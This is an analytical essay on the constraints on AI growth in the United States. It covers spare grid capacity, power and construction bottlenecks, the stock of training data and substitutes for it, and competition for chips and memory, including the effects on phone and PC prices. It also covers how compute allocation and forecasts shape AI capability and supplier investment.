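Utilities build enough power plants to meet demand in the few hottest and coldest hours of the year, so much of their capacity stands idle at other times. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could fit into this idle capacity. They used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that make up about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new demand to each area, then cut it back whenever the total would have passed the area's previous seasonal peak.

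| Energy the new users give up each year | New demand that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of a percent of a year is about 22 hours. The new users would spread that loss over 85 hours, so on average they would give up about a quarter of their demand during a cut. A data centre could do this by slowing some of its chips, postponing work that isn't urgent or switching to batteries.

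The estimate of 76 GW is above the minimum of 50 GW that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected the American AI sector to need by 2028. But the Duke calculation leaves out limits on the power lines inside each area, so it may count spare power that can't reach a particular site. It also assumes that the plants that met past peaks in demand will still be available, and that no other new users will use the same spare capacity. The real figure is therefore probably lower, especially in places like northern Virginia where data centres cluster.

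Most of this capacity already exists, so flexible users could add to the national supply of computing sooner than new power plants could. RTO Insider mentions a later analysis that modelled much faster connection for data centres that agree to be flexible and secure some of their own generation. Utilities would still need contracts that reward flexibility and equipment to enforce it. Under FERC's October decision, PJM can't use the plan it proposed to impose cuts in power use on new users.

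### Whether power limits AI in the United States

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, largely because AI companies can pay so much for it.

Paying more for power can cost a data centre developer less than waiting for it. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a 1 GW data centre at about $30 billion and cites an Epoch estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant to run it. If the plant cost twice as much, the total would rise from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, or by about 10%. If the data centre's equipment lasted five years, each idle year would waste around $6 billion, which is more than the plant's original price.

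Higher electricity prices would also do little to deter the owners of AI chips. An H100 and its share of the data centre draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, tripling the price of power would cost its owner only another 22 cents an hour. An aluminium smelter, for which electricity is around a third of costs, would close long before the price tripled.

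But willingness to pay has not always been enough. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years while the city's utility upgraded its grid. That same month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings. DIGITIMES described a similar problem across North America a year later.

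When turbines and transformers are scarce, a rich buyer can get one sooner only by making another customer wait longer, but high prices also attract new suppliers. In December 2025 Crusoe ordered 29 turbines, with a total capacity of 1.21 GW, from Boom Supersonic, which had until then been developing an airliner. Boom planned to start deliveries in 2027, so even this new supplier would take more than a year to deliver.

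Skilled workers may be harder to add than machines. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that the 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene had more than 5,000 workers and calculates that 100 GW would need 417,000 at the same ratio. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. The calculation assumes that companies build all 100 GW at once. If crews moved from one site to the next, the country would need far fewer workers, but the work would take longer.

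Money helps least against local opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications (reported by DCD alongside *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). A developer can offer a county more tax revenue or quieter machines, but paying more for electricity won't win over a board that still refuses. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permitting and political opposition are becoming tighter limits.

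Epoch is probably right that expensive power won't stop the growth of American AI, but the argument is much weaker for any single year. An AI company willing to pay three times the normal price can attract new supply by 2030, but in 2027 it will mostly be bidding for generators and connections that already exist or are on order. Power can therefore be the binding limit on next year's capacity even if it does little to limit capacity four years from now.

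### How far ahead capacity is set

If a data centre's roof has to be finished about 150 days before first operation, most data centres that will start operating by early May 2027 already have roofs in early December 2026. A forecast published now can still affect how quickly technicians fit out those buildings, but it can add few others. Most new capacity at the end of 2027 will come from sites where construction has already begun. The main exceptions are existing buildings and container modules, and both still need power.

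A developer who already has a grid agreement or generators on order could build a data centre by the end of 2028 on land that is empty today. A forecast could lead her to go ahead with such a site or to drop it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two to three years for a very large data centre or a power plant, which is a better guide for a site with neither a grid agreement nor generators on order. By 2030 developers will have had time to build on almost any site, and capacity will depend more on power plants, transformers and local consent.

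Bad news can have an effect sooner than good news, as with chip factories and turbines, because a company can stop work on a half-finished building within weeks or leave a finished one without chips.

One company can move much faster than the country because it needs only a small part of the available supply. The 35 turbines at Colossus had a combined capacity of about 420 MW. Developers would need about 4,200 such turbines to supply the 50 GW that Anthropic expected the sector to need by 2028. If one developer buys another's earlier delivery slot for turbines, the buyer's data centre may open two years sooner, but the seller's opens later and total national capacity that year stays about the same.

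## The stock of training data

AI companies also need data to train their models. The stock of human writing grows slowly, and forecasts are unlikely to change that rate much. But if researchers find a way to train models better on the same text, or to use other kinds of data, they can apply it in the next training run without waiting for a factory or a power plant to be built.

### How much text there is

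The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.8 English words.)

They began with Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains roughly

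250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their own estimate of 510 trillion comes from a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number. This raises the estimate because the index is more likely to be far larger than 250 billion pages than far smaller. After removing duplicates, they judged that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on. They also allowed for developers using the same text more than once, which makes the stock two to five times larger in effect. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples the effective stock, the result is about 300 trillion.

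In 2024 the largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. The researchers combined this trend with a second projection, in which growth slows as computing becomes harder to expand. Their median estimate for when the whole stock would be used was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Companies that train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the stock sooner.

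Demand for training data grows so fast that the size of the stock has little effect on when it runs out. Twice as much text would last only nine or ten months longer. Paying people to write more would barely help either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

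### How the forecast changed

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, though Fortune (2024) gave the date as 2026. That version estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half came from the web and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers.

Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, which made the estimate five times larger. The finding that models can train on the same text several times increased it by another factor of two to five. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the first change delays the date by almost two years and the second by ten months to almost two years. Together they explain most of the move from 2024 to 2028.

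Published dataset sizes stayed on trend for at least another year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, 2.4 times as many, though some of that text was synthetic. Smaller developers still use less. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens, including synthetic code. The leading American companies don't publish their totals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock they have used. The 80% interval began only this year, so it is too early to judge the 2028 date.

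### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to test how well repeated text substitutes for new text. They trained their largest model, which had 8.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), for four epochs, or complete passes, on 44 billion tokens. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

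They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 times, but no number of epochs can be worth more than 16 times.

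A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, reduced this problem with much stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by continually pulling a model's parameters towards zero. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With 200 million tokens, five averaged models did as well as ordinary training would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimate that with unlimited computing the factor would be 5.17. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, started from similarly strong weight decay and also trained their models on copies of the text with random words hidden. This improved the models as much as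 a further increase in text of about 1.3 times would have.

Both teams tested their methods on a few billion tokens at most, a tiny fraction of the 300 trillion that Epoch AI counts. Findings from 2026 differ on how much of the gain would remain at full size. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that R\* falls as models and datasets grow. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives an R\* of about 4 at 600 million parameters, the largest size they trained, and about 0.6 at 70 billion. Repeating the larger model's data could then make it worth at most 1.6 times as much, instead of 16 times.

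That may be too pessimistic. Qin and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences throughout, but Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learns best from repeated text in batches of 64. With smaller batches, the most useful number of epochs rose from 8 to 20, and other changes to the training method raised it to 32. However, developers can't easily spread small batches over many chips, so training takes longer. Min's extrapolation suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens could need more than 20 years to get nearly the full benefit. A company that wanted to finish sooner would have to use larger batches and accept a smaller gain.

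If Qin and colleagues are right, Epoch AI's allowance for repetition is too high for the largest models. With a factor of 1.6 instead of 3, the stock would be about 160 trillion tokens, but at 2.4-fold annual growth this would bring the date forward by less than a year.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new training text, known as synthetic data, often by rephrasing existing documents. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of training.

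Synthetic text works best when mixed with human writing. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large datasets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and model-written textbooks alone were clearly worse. They also looked for "model collapse", in which models that learn from other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. After one round of training, they found no sign of it with rephrased text, but some mixtures containing model-written textbooks fitted the pattern.

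Repeatedly rephrasing the same documents has diminishing returns. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document 32 times. This had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much original text, and further rewrites would probably have added little. Inserting model-written explanations into each document to make one long text raised the factor to 1.80. But Llama had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so some of the gain may come from text outside the experiment, though the researchers don't think this explains all of it.

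*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more extreme test by the French company Pleias and several universities. They turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, and trained small models only on this text. A model with about 600 million parameters came within five percentage points of Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3 on multiple-choice tests, after training on a small fraction of the number of tokens used for Qwen3. It did much worse on tests that reward broad web knowledge, which its source articles didn't cover.

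### Images, video and private data

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video, at about 30 tokens per image or second of video. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text would roughly quadruple the stock. Even if a second of video were as useful for training as 30 tokens of text, the larger stock would last only about 20 months longer than the text alone at the same growth rate.

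Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion more tokens. The researchers estimated that using all of this would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubted that anyone could. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, and competing companies control the platforms.

Companies can license some data that isn't freely available. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023. In early 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and that May News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. News archives are tiny by the standards of AI training. A newspaper that published 500 articles a day for 50 years, at 1,000 tokens each, would have about 9 billion tokens, or 0.003% of Epoch AI's 300 trillion. Buyers are probably paying for quality, current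 news and protection from lawsuits.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning has reduced developers' dependence on new text more than any other change. A developer gives a model tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes it more likely to reuse the methods that succeeded. The model thus produces its own training data, as long as the developer has suitable tasks and enough computing power.

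Developers call a set of such tasks, with the software to run and check them, an environment. Barber and Denain describe environments as central to how leading companies train their models, and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved through reinforcement learning and other training after the main text stage. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI had problems with its text training in that period and has since fixed them, so a shortage of text may not be why it kept using GPT-4o.

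Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more high-quality text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. It adds that data could still run short, because skills learned on one kind of task seem to transfer only partly to others and little data demonstrates good judgement in research. Companies may have to record experts at work or build training environments for each part of a researcher's job.

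### Whether the warning defeated itself

The warning reached a wide audience. In June 2024 Fortune quoted Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the forecast, as saying that there was "a serious bottleneck here". Training has not stalled since, but that alone doesn't show that people avoided a shortage by acting on the warning. Part of the 2022 forecast was wrong regardless of how people responded to it, because it underestimated the amount of usable web text.

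Research on repeated text is the clearest sign of a reaction to the 2022 forecast. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the forecast as a reason for their experiments, and about a year later Villalobos and colleagues used the results to raise their estimate of the stock. The forecast thus prompted work that made its own projected date later by between ten months and two years. Most of the later papers on repeated and synthetic text also cite the forecast, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats several of these methods as competing ways to use computing power once the text has run out.

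A citation doesn't show what the researchers would have done without the forecast, though, and they had other reasons to expect a shortage. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that most large models would have done better with far more text. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that, by its rules, a model with 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, which is more than Epoch AI's first estimate of the whole stock of high-quality text. By the month the forecast appeared, Meta had trained its Galactica models on 4.25 passes through their training data. Any company that trained large models could see from its own datasets that good text was limited.

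Most of the substitutes are also useful when text is plentiful. Rephrased text makes training faster, and reinforcement learning teaches skills that are hard to learn from reading. The licensing deals came after the warning, but copyright owners were also starting to sue AI companies at the time, and the deals were too small to delay a shortage by much. The forecast probably brought some public research forward by months and had less effect on what the leading companies did.

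Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a scarcity of training data would draw much more money into synthetic data and more efficient learning, and they expected these efforts to succeed.

A forecast of the amount of human-written text therefore does not change that amount, whereas a forecast that training will stall for lack of text can affect whether it does. The evidence supports the first claim only for the raw stock. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion includes an allowance for repetition, so new research can change it within months. The amount of available text, like chip output, is also much easier to cut than to raise, since owners can withdraw their text. *It's All Training* notes that some websites have taken measures to keep their content out of training datasets, and a forecast that text is becoming scarce and valuable gives others a reason to do the same.

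Developers clearly can respond to a predicted stall, even if this warning had only a modest effect on them. But most of their responses use more computing. Training for sixteen epochs takes sixteen times as much computing as training for one. With only 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues used about 7,000 times as much computing to get their best result as a single pass with a model of the standard size would take. Over the next year, a company alarmed by a forecast can move chips from ordinary text training to reinforcement learning or synthetic data, but it can't get many more than it has already ordered.

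## What forecasts can still move when total supply is fixed

When factories can't make more chips, a buyer who believes an optimistic forecast can still outbid others for the available supply, put the chips it already has to a different use, or run better software on them. Total output stays the same, but who gets the chips and what they pay can change within weeks. Buyers can do all this without waiting for new factories, so lead times limit how forecasts affect what AI can do less than they limit how forecasts affect the number of chips shipped.

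### How much AI can take from other industries

If AI companies already hold a share s of a fixed supply, they can increase their holding by a factor of at most 1/s, which would require taking the entire supply. In the table below, the shares of wafers, packaging and HBM are Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest American chip designers. The share of memory comes from the market research firm IDC and counts supply agreements and locked-in AI orders, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026).

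| Supply | Share already taken | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | About 11% (2024 and 2025) | 9 |
| Memory of all kinds | About half (late 2026) | 2 |
| Advanced packaging | About 87% (2025) | 1.15 |
| HBM | About 97% (late 2025) | 1.03 |

Chip designers have the most room to outbid other buyers for logic wafers, but extra wafers add no AI chips while packaging or memory is the binding limit. Epoch AI points out that almost all advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes to AI, so designers have few other buyers to outbid there. Memory makers can still convert ordinary lines to HBM, which leaves less memory for phones and PCs.

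### Phones and PCs

IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) describes how Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved clean-room space and investment from consumer memory to HBM and other memory for data centres. IDC expected 2026 supply to grow by only 16% for DRAM, which holds the data a device is working on, and 17% for NAND, which stores files when the power is off. It called the competition between AI and consumer devices for this slow-growing supply a zero-sum game.

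The change soon raised prices for consumers. By August 2026, memory cost over 300% more than a year earlier (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). In the first three quarters of the year, the average PC price rose by about 20% and shipments fell by 7%, according to IDC data reported in 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026). For all of 2026, IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14%, to 1.09 billion, and the average phone price to rise by almost 29%, to $586. It expects shipments of 953 million phones in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012.

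Makers of cheap phones have lost the most. In late 2025, memory made up 15–20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone, so paying four times as much for it would raise the total cost of parts by 45–60%. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Apple and Samsung are partly protected because they can secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments by 15.8%.

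These cuts free less memory for AI than one might expect from the number of phones. IDC forecasts 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If each missing phone would have held 6 gigabytes of DRAM, the cuts would free enough capacity for about 630 million gigabytes of HBM, which would supply 2.2 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is about 8% of the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES expects for 2027.

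IDC has had trouble predicting how much the phone industry would lose. These are its successive forecasts for 2026:

| Date of forecast | Change in phone shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| December 2025, pessimistic scenario | −5.2% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% |
| About May 2026 | −13.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% |

In February, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) already forecast a decline more than twice as large as the pessimistic scenario of two months before. Between August and December, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 by about 30 million phones and cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million. Some buyers may have brought their purchases forward because they expected higher prices. Shops were stocking up for that reason in December 2025, and IDC now advises people to buy this winter. A forecast of rising prices can therefore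 move sales from one year to another without increasing the supply of memory.

IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, and expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first. Until then, AI companies can take more memory from other buyers, but the amount left to take shrinks each time they do.

### Shares among AI companies

AI companies can also take computing from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, together 18% of the 16 million then in operation. That total assumes new chips take one quarter to install. If they take two, about 12 million were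 in operation and the share was 24%.

Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million. Epoch thinks the rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

The two companies can therefore grow faster than the world's stock of chips, but only for a few years. In Epoch's example, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their computing grows 33% faster than the total, so after t years

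share = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The two companies' share of the world's computing capacity would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so the companies would have to slow down before then. They could reach that limit sooner, because Epoch AI has since found that the world's capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year. If the two companies still quadrupled theirs every year, their share would double in 1.6 years and reach 100% in 3.7.

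Once they have used up this room, their computing can grow only as fast as the total. In the example, growth would slow from fourfold to threefold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from six months to seven and a half. Epoch calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep up fourfold growth, even though chips keep getting cheaper for their performance. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Since $1 trillion is already almost 1% of the world's yearly output, Epoch considers such increases feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

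Long cloud contracts commit much of the remaining computing, but a company can sometimes pay for access. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 equalled a quarter of Anthropic's estimated computing at the end of 2025. The deal added nothing to the world's total computing, and Epoch thinks Anthropic may have paid well above the usual price.

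Anthropic needed the extra computing partly because it had planned for slower growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some competitors were taking too much risk. The newsletter writer taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand for AI computing and that OpenAI's larger bet was right. The two companies had different shares of the available computing partly because their leaders had acted on different forecasts.

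Anthropic has since spent heavily to catch up. Its quarterly spending on computing was reportedly about $3 billion at the start of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on leading companies' expansion. A persuasive demand forecast can help one of these companies raise money and outbid the others, even in a year when the forecast can't increase total chip output.

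### Rental prices

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, and they can change their prices much faster than anyone can build a data centre. Epoch reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. From 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four models of Nvidia chip by 17–21% (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

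Old chips have become more expensive to rent too. On Nvidia's earnings call in November, its finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, for up to twice the original price. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that the newer Vera Rubin systems were already shipping in volume by then. Rents for old chips would normally fall if there were enough new ones.

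Nobody publishes a single market price, so the size of the increase depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual deals in mid-October with a median advertised rate of $3.53, which was 29% higher. An analyst who compared an advertised rate from one month with a transaction price from another could find a large change even if prices had not moved.

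When supply is fixed, prices have to change a lot to offset a change in demand. Suppose a forecast makes renters want 10% more computing at the current price, and each 1% increase in price reduces the amount they want by about 0.5%. If no more chips are available, the price has to rise by about 21% to bring demand back down to the existing supply. A forecast of higher rents can also make itself true, because renters who believe it sign longer contracts now and leave fewer chips for everyone else. If they stop believing it, prices can fall just as quickly. Even without such a change in belief, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose by 4.7% in the last full week of November while that of the B300 fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

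Customers have meanwhile been paying less per token. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At a 9-fold fall, with chip rents up by 30%, each hour on a chip would have to produce about 12 times as many tokens of the same quality to cover its rent. Smaller models and better software make this possible.

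People use far more AI when it gets cheaper, so these savings haven't left chips idle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that usage was growing faster than costs were falling, and that the industry was buying too little computing to meet demand, despite record investment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

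### Research, training and customers

An AI company divides its chips between research, training new models and inference, which means running finished models for customers. Much of the hardware can do all three, so managers can change the division without buying more chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and about half for inference. The share for research and training was larger in 2024, when most of the research computing went into experiments and less went into the final training of the models it released.

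OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Moving a tenth of that computing power from customers to research would have increased its research computing by 20%. A forecast that a rival was about to overtake it could prompt such a decision. By comparison, a forecast 20% above committed chip output might raise world chip output by about 2% within a year, even on generous assumptions.

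But moving chips to research would have cut OpenAI's inference capacity by 20% while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, so it would have had to turn customers away, slow its service or raise prices. It would also have lost some of the revenue that pays for its next chips. A company can move chips this way more easily for a few months before a major release than every year.

### From computing to capability

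The amount of computing in the world is only a rough guide to what AI can do with it. Capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6-fold a year and plain computing 2.6-fold, so an average H100-equivalent could run 77% more agent work than a year earlier. Most of this gain probably came from better memory and better links between chips, so it depends on new hardware from the same factories. A forecast of H100-equivalents alone will underestimate how much work new chips can do, but its readers can't do much to speed up the hardware gains.

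Readers have more influence over software, because engineers can run a better program on chips that are already installed. To see how much this matters, we need a measure of capability and an estimate of how capability depends on computing.

METR, a group that tests AI models, measures an AI agent's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes half of the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon Y as

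Y = F(A · C)

where C is the computing used to train the model and A measures how much good algorithms multiply its effect. If A doubles, the same chips achieve as much as twice as many would have done before.

To estimate F, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within each family were nearly the same, so differences in time horizon came mostly from computing. Y grows roughly as A · C to the power 0.454, so ten times as much computing gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models.

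By one estimate, better algorithms multiplied the effect of computing by about 3.5 each year. If training computing stayed the same for a year and algorithms still improved at that rate, the time horizon would grow by about 77%, or nearly six months of progress at the historical pace. But the 3.5 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

By the same formula, a forecast can change capability only slightly through chips alone. If the 2% increase in chip output reached every training run, the time horizon would be 0.9% longer, or about three days of progress. If OpenAI used 20% more computing for training as well as experiments, its time horizon would be about 9% longer, or 25 days of progress. A forecast that prompted researchers to find one good algorithm a few months early could have a larger effect than either.

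However, researchers need computing to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the computing used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and a positive β means that each further improvement is harder to find. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of E. If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. If the model also includes human researchers, whose numbers keep growing, halving the growth of computing would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

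Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. An agent that completes month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. The 80% milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it has to come after growth slows. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, both delays would be even longer.

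These results depend heavily on the assumption that computing, not labour, limits research on algorithms. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to keep progress fast with the same chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, predicts that more work on algorithms will partly offset any slowdown in computing. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for AI that can complete month-long tasks.

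For the next year or so, a capability forecast can change its outcome through software and the way companies use the chips they have. This effect is hard to measure because algorithmic progress is so uncertain that even a large response would be hard to tell from chance. Further ahead, the supply of chips matters more, but investors who read a forecast of a slowdown starting in 2028 still have time to order some of the equipment that would make the slowdown milder.

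## How forecasts lead to new capacity, and sometimes too much

A forecast leads to a new factory only if a supplier believes it and pays for the construction. TSMC took about two years after the AI boom began to make that commitment, nearly as long as it needs to build a factory. Suppliers distrust forecasts because an idle factory is so expensive, and buyers now offer deposits and binding contracts to persuade them. But buyers who fear a shortage may also ask for more than they need, and suppliers can build too much if they believe every request.

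### Four parts of the delay

A supplier has to believe that demand will last, commit money, build the factory and ramp up production. For TSMC's response to the AI boom, the four parts look roughly like this:

| Part | Time |
|---|---|
| Belief | About two years, from late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Commitment | Months, for budgets, land and tool orders |
| Construction | Two to three years |
| Ramp-up | One to two years |

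Factories that TSMC decided to build in early 2025 should therefore reach full output between 2028 and 2030. Lead times are usually measured from the order, not the forecast, so an analyst who bases F(h) in the horizon formula on lead times alone will expect a forecast to raise output sooner than it can.

A chip factory's tools cost far more than its building, so a company can put up the building early and decide on the tools later. A large tool order is therefore better evidence that a company believes forecasts of demand than an announcement of a new site. SK Hynix has ordered $7.9 billion of EUV machines from ASML, for purchase by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record 8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines* cites an analyst who estimates that the order covers about 30 machines, four more than he had expected.

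ASML has to go through the same four parts before it can make more machines, and so do its suppliers. Doubt at any one company can delay the whole chain, even if every other company believes the forecast.

### Why TSMC hesitated

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TSMC's capital spending then fell for two years:

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3 billion |
| 2023 | About $30 billion |
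| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion |

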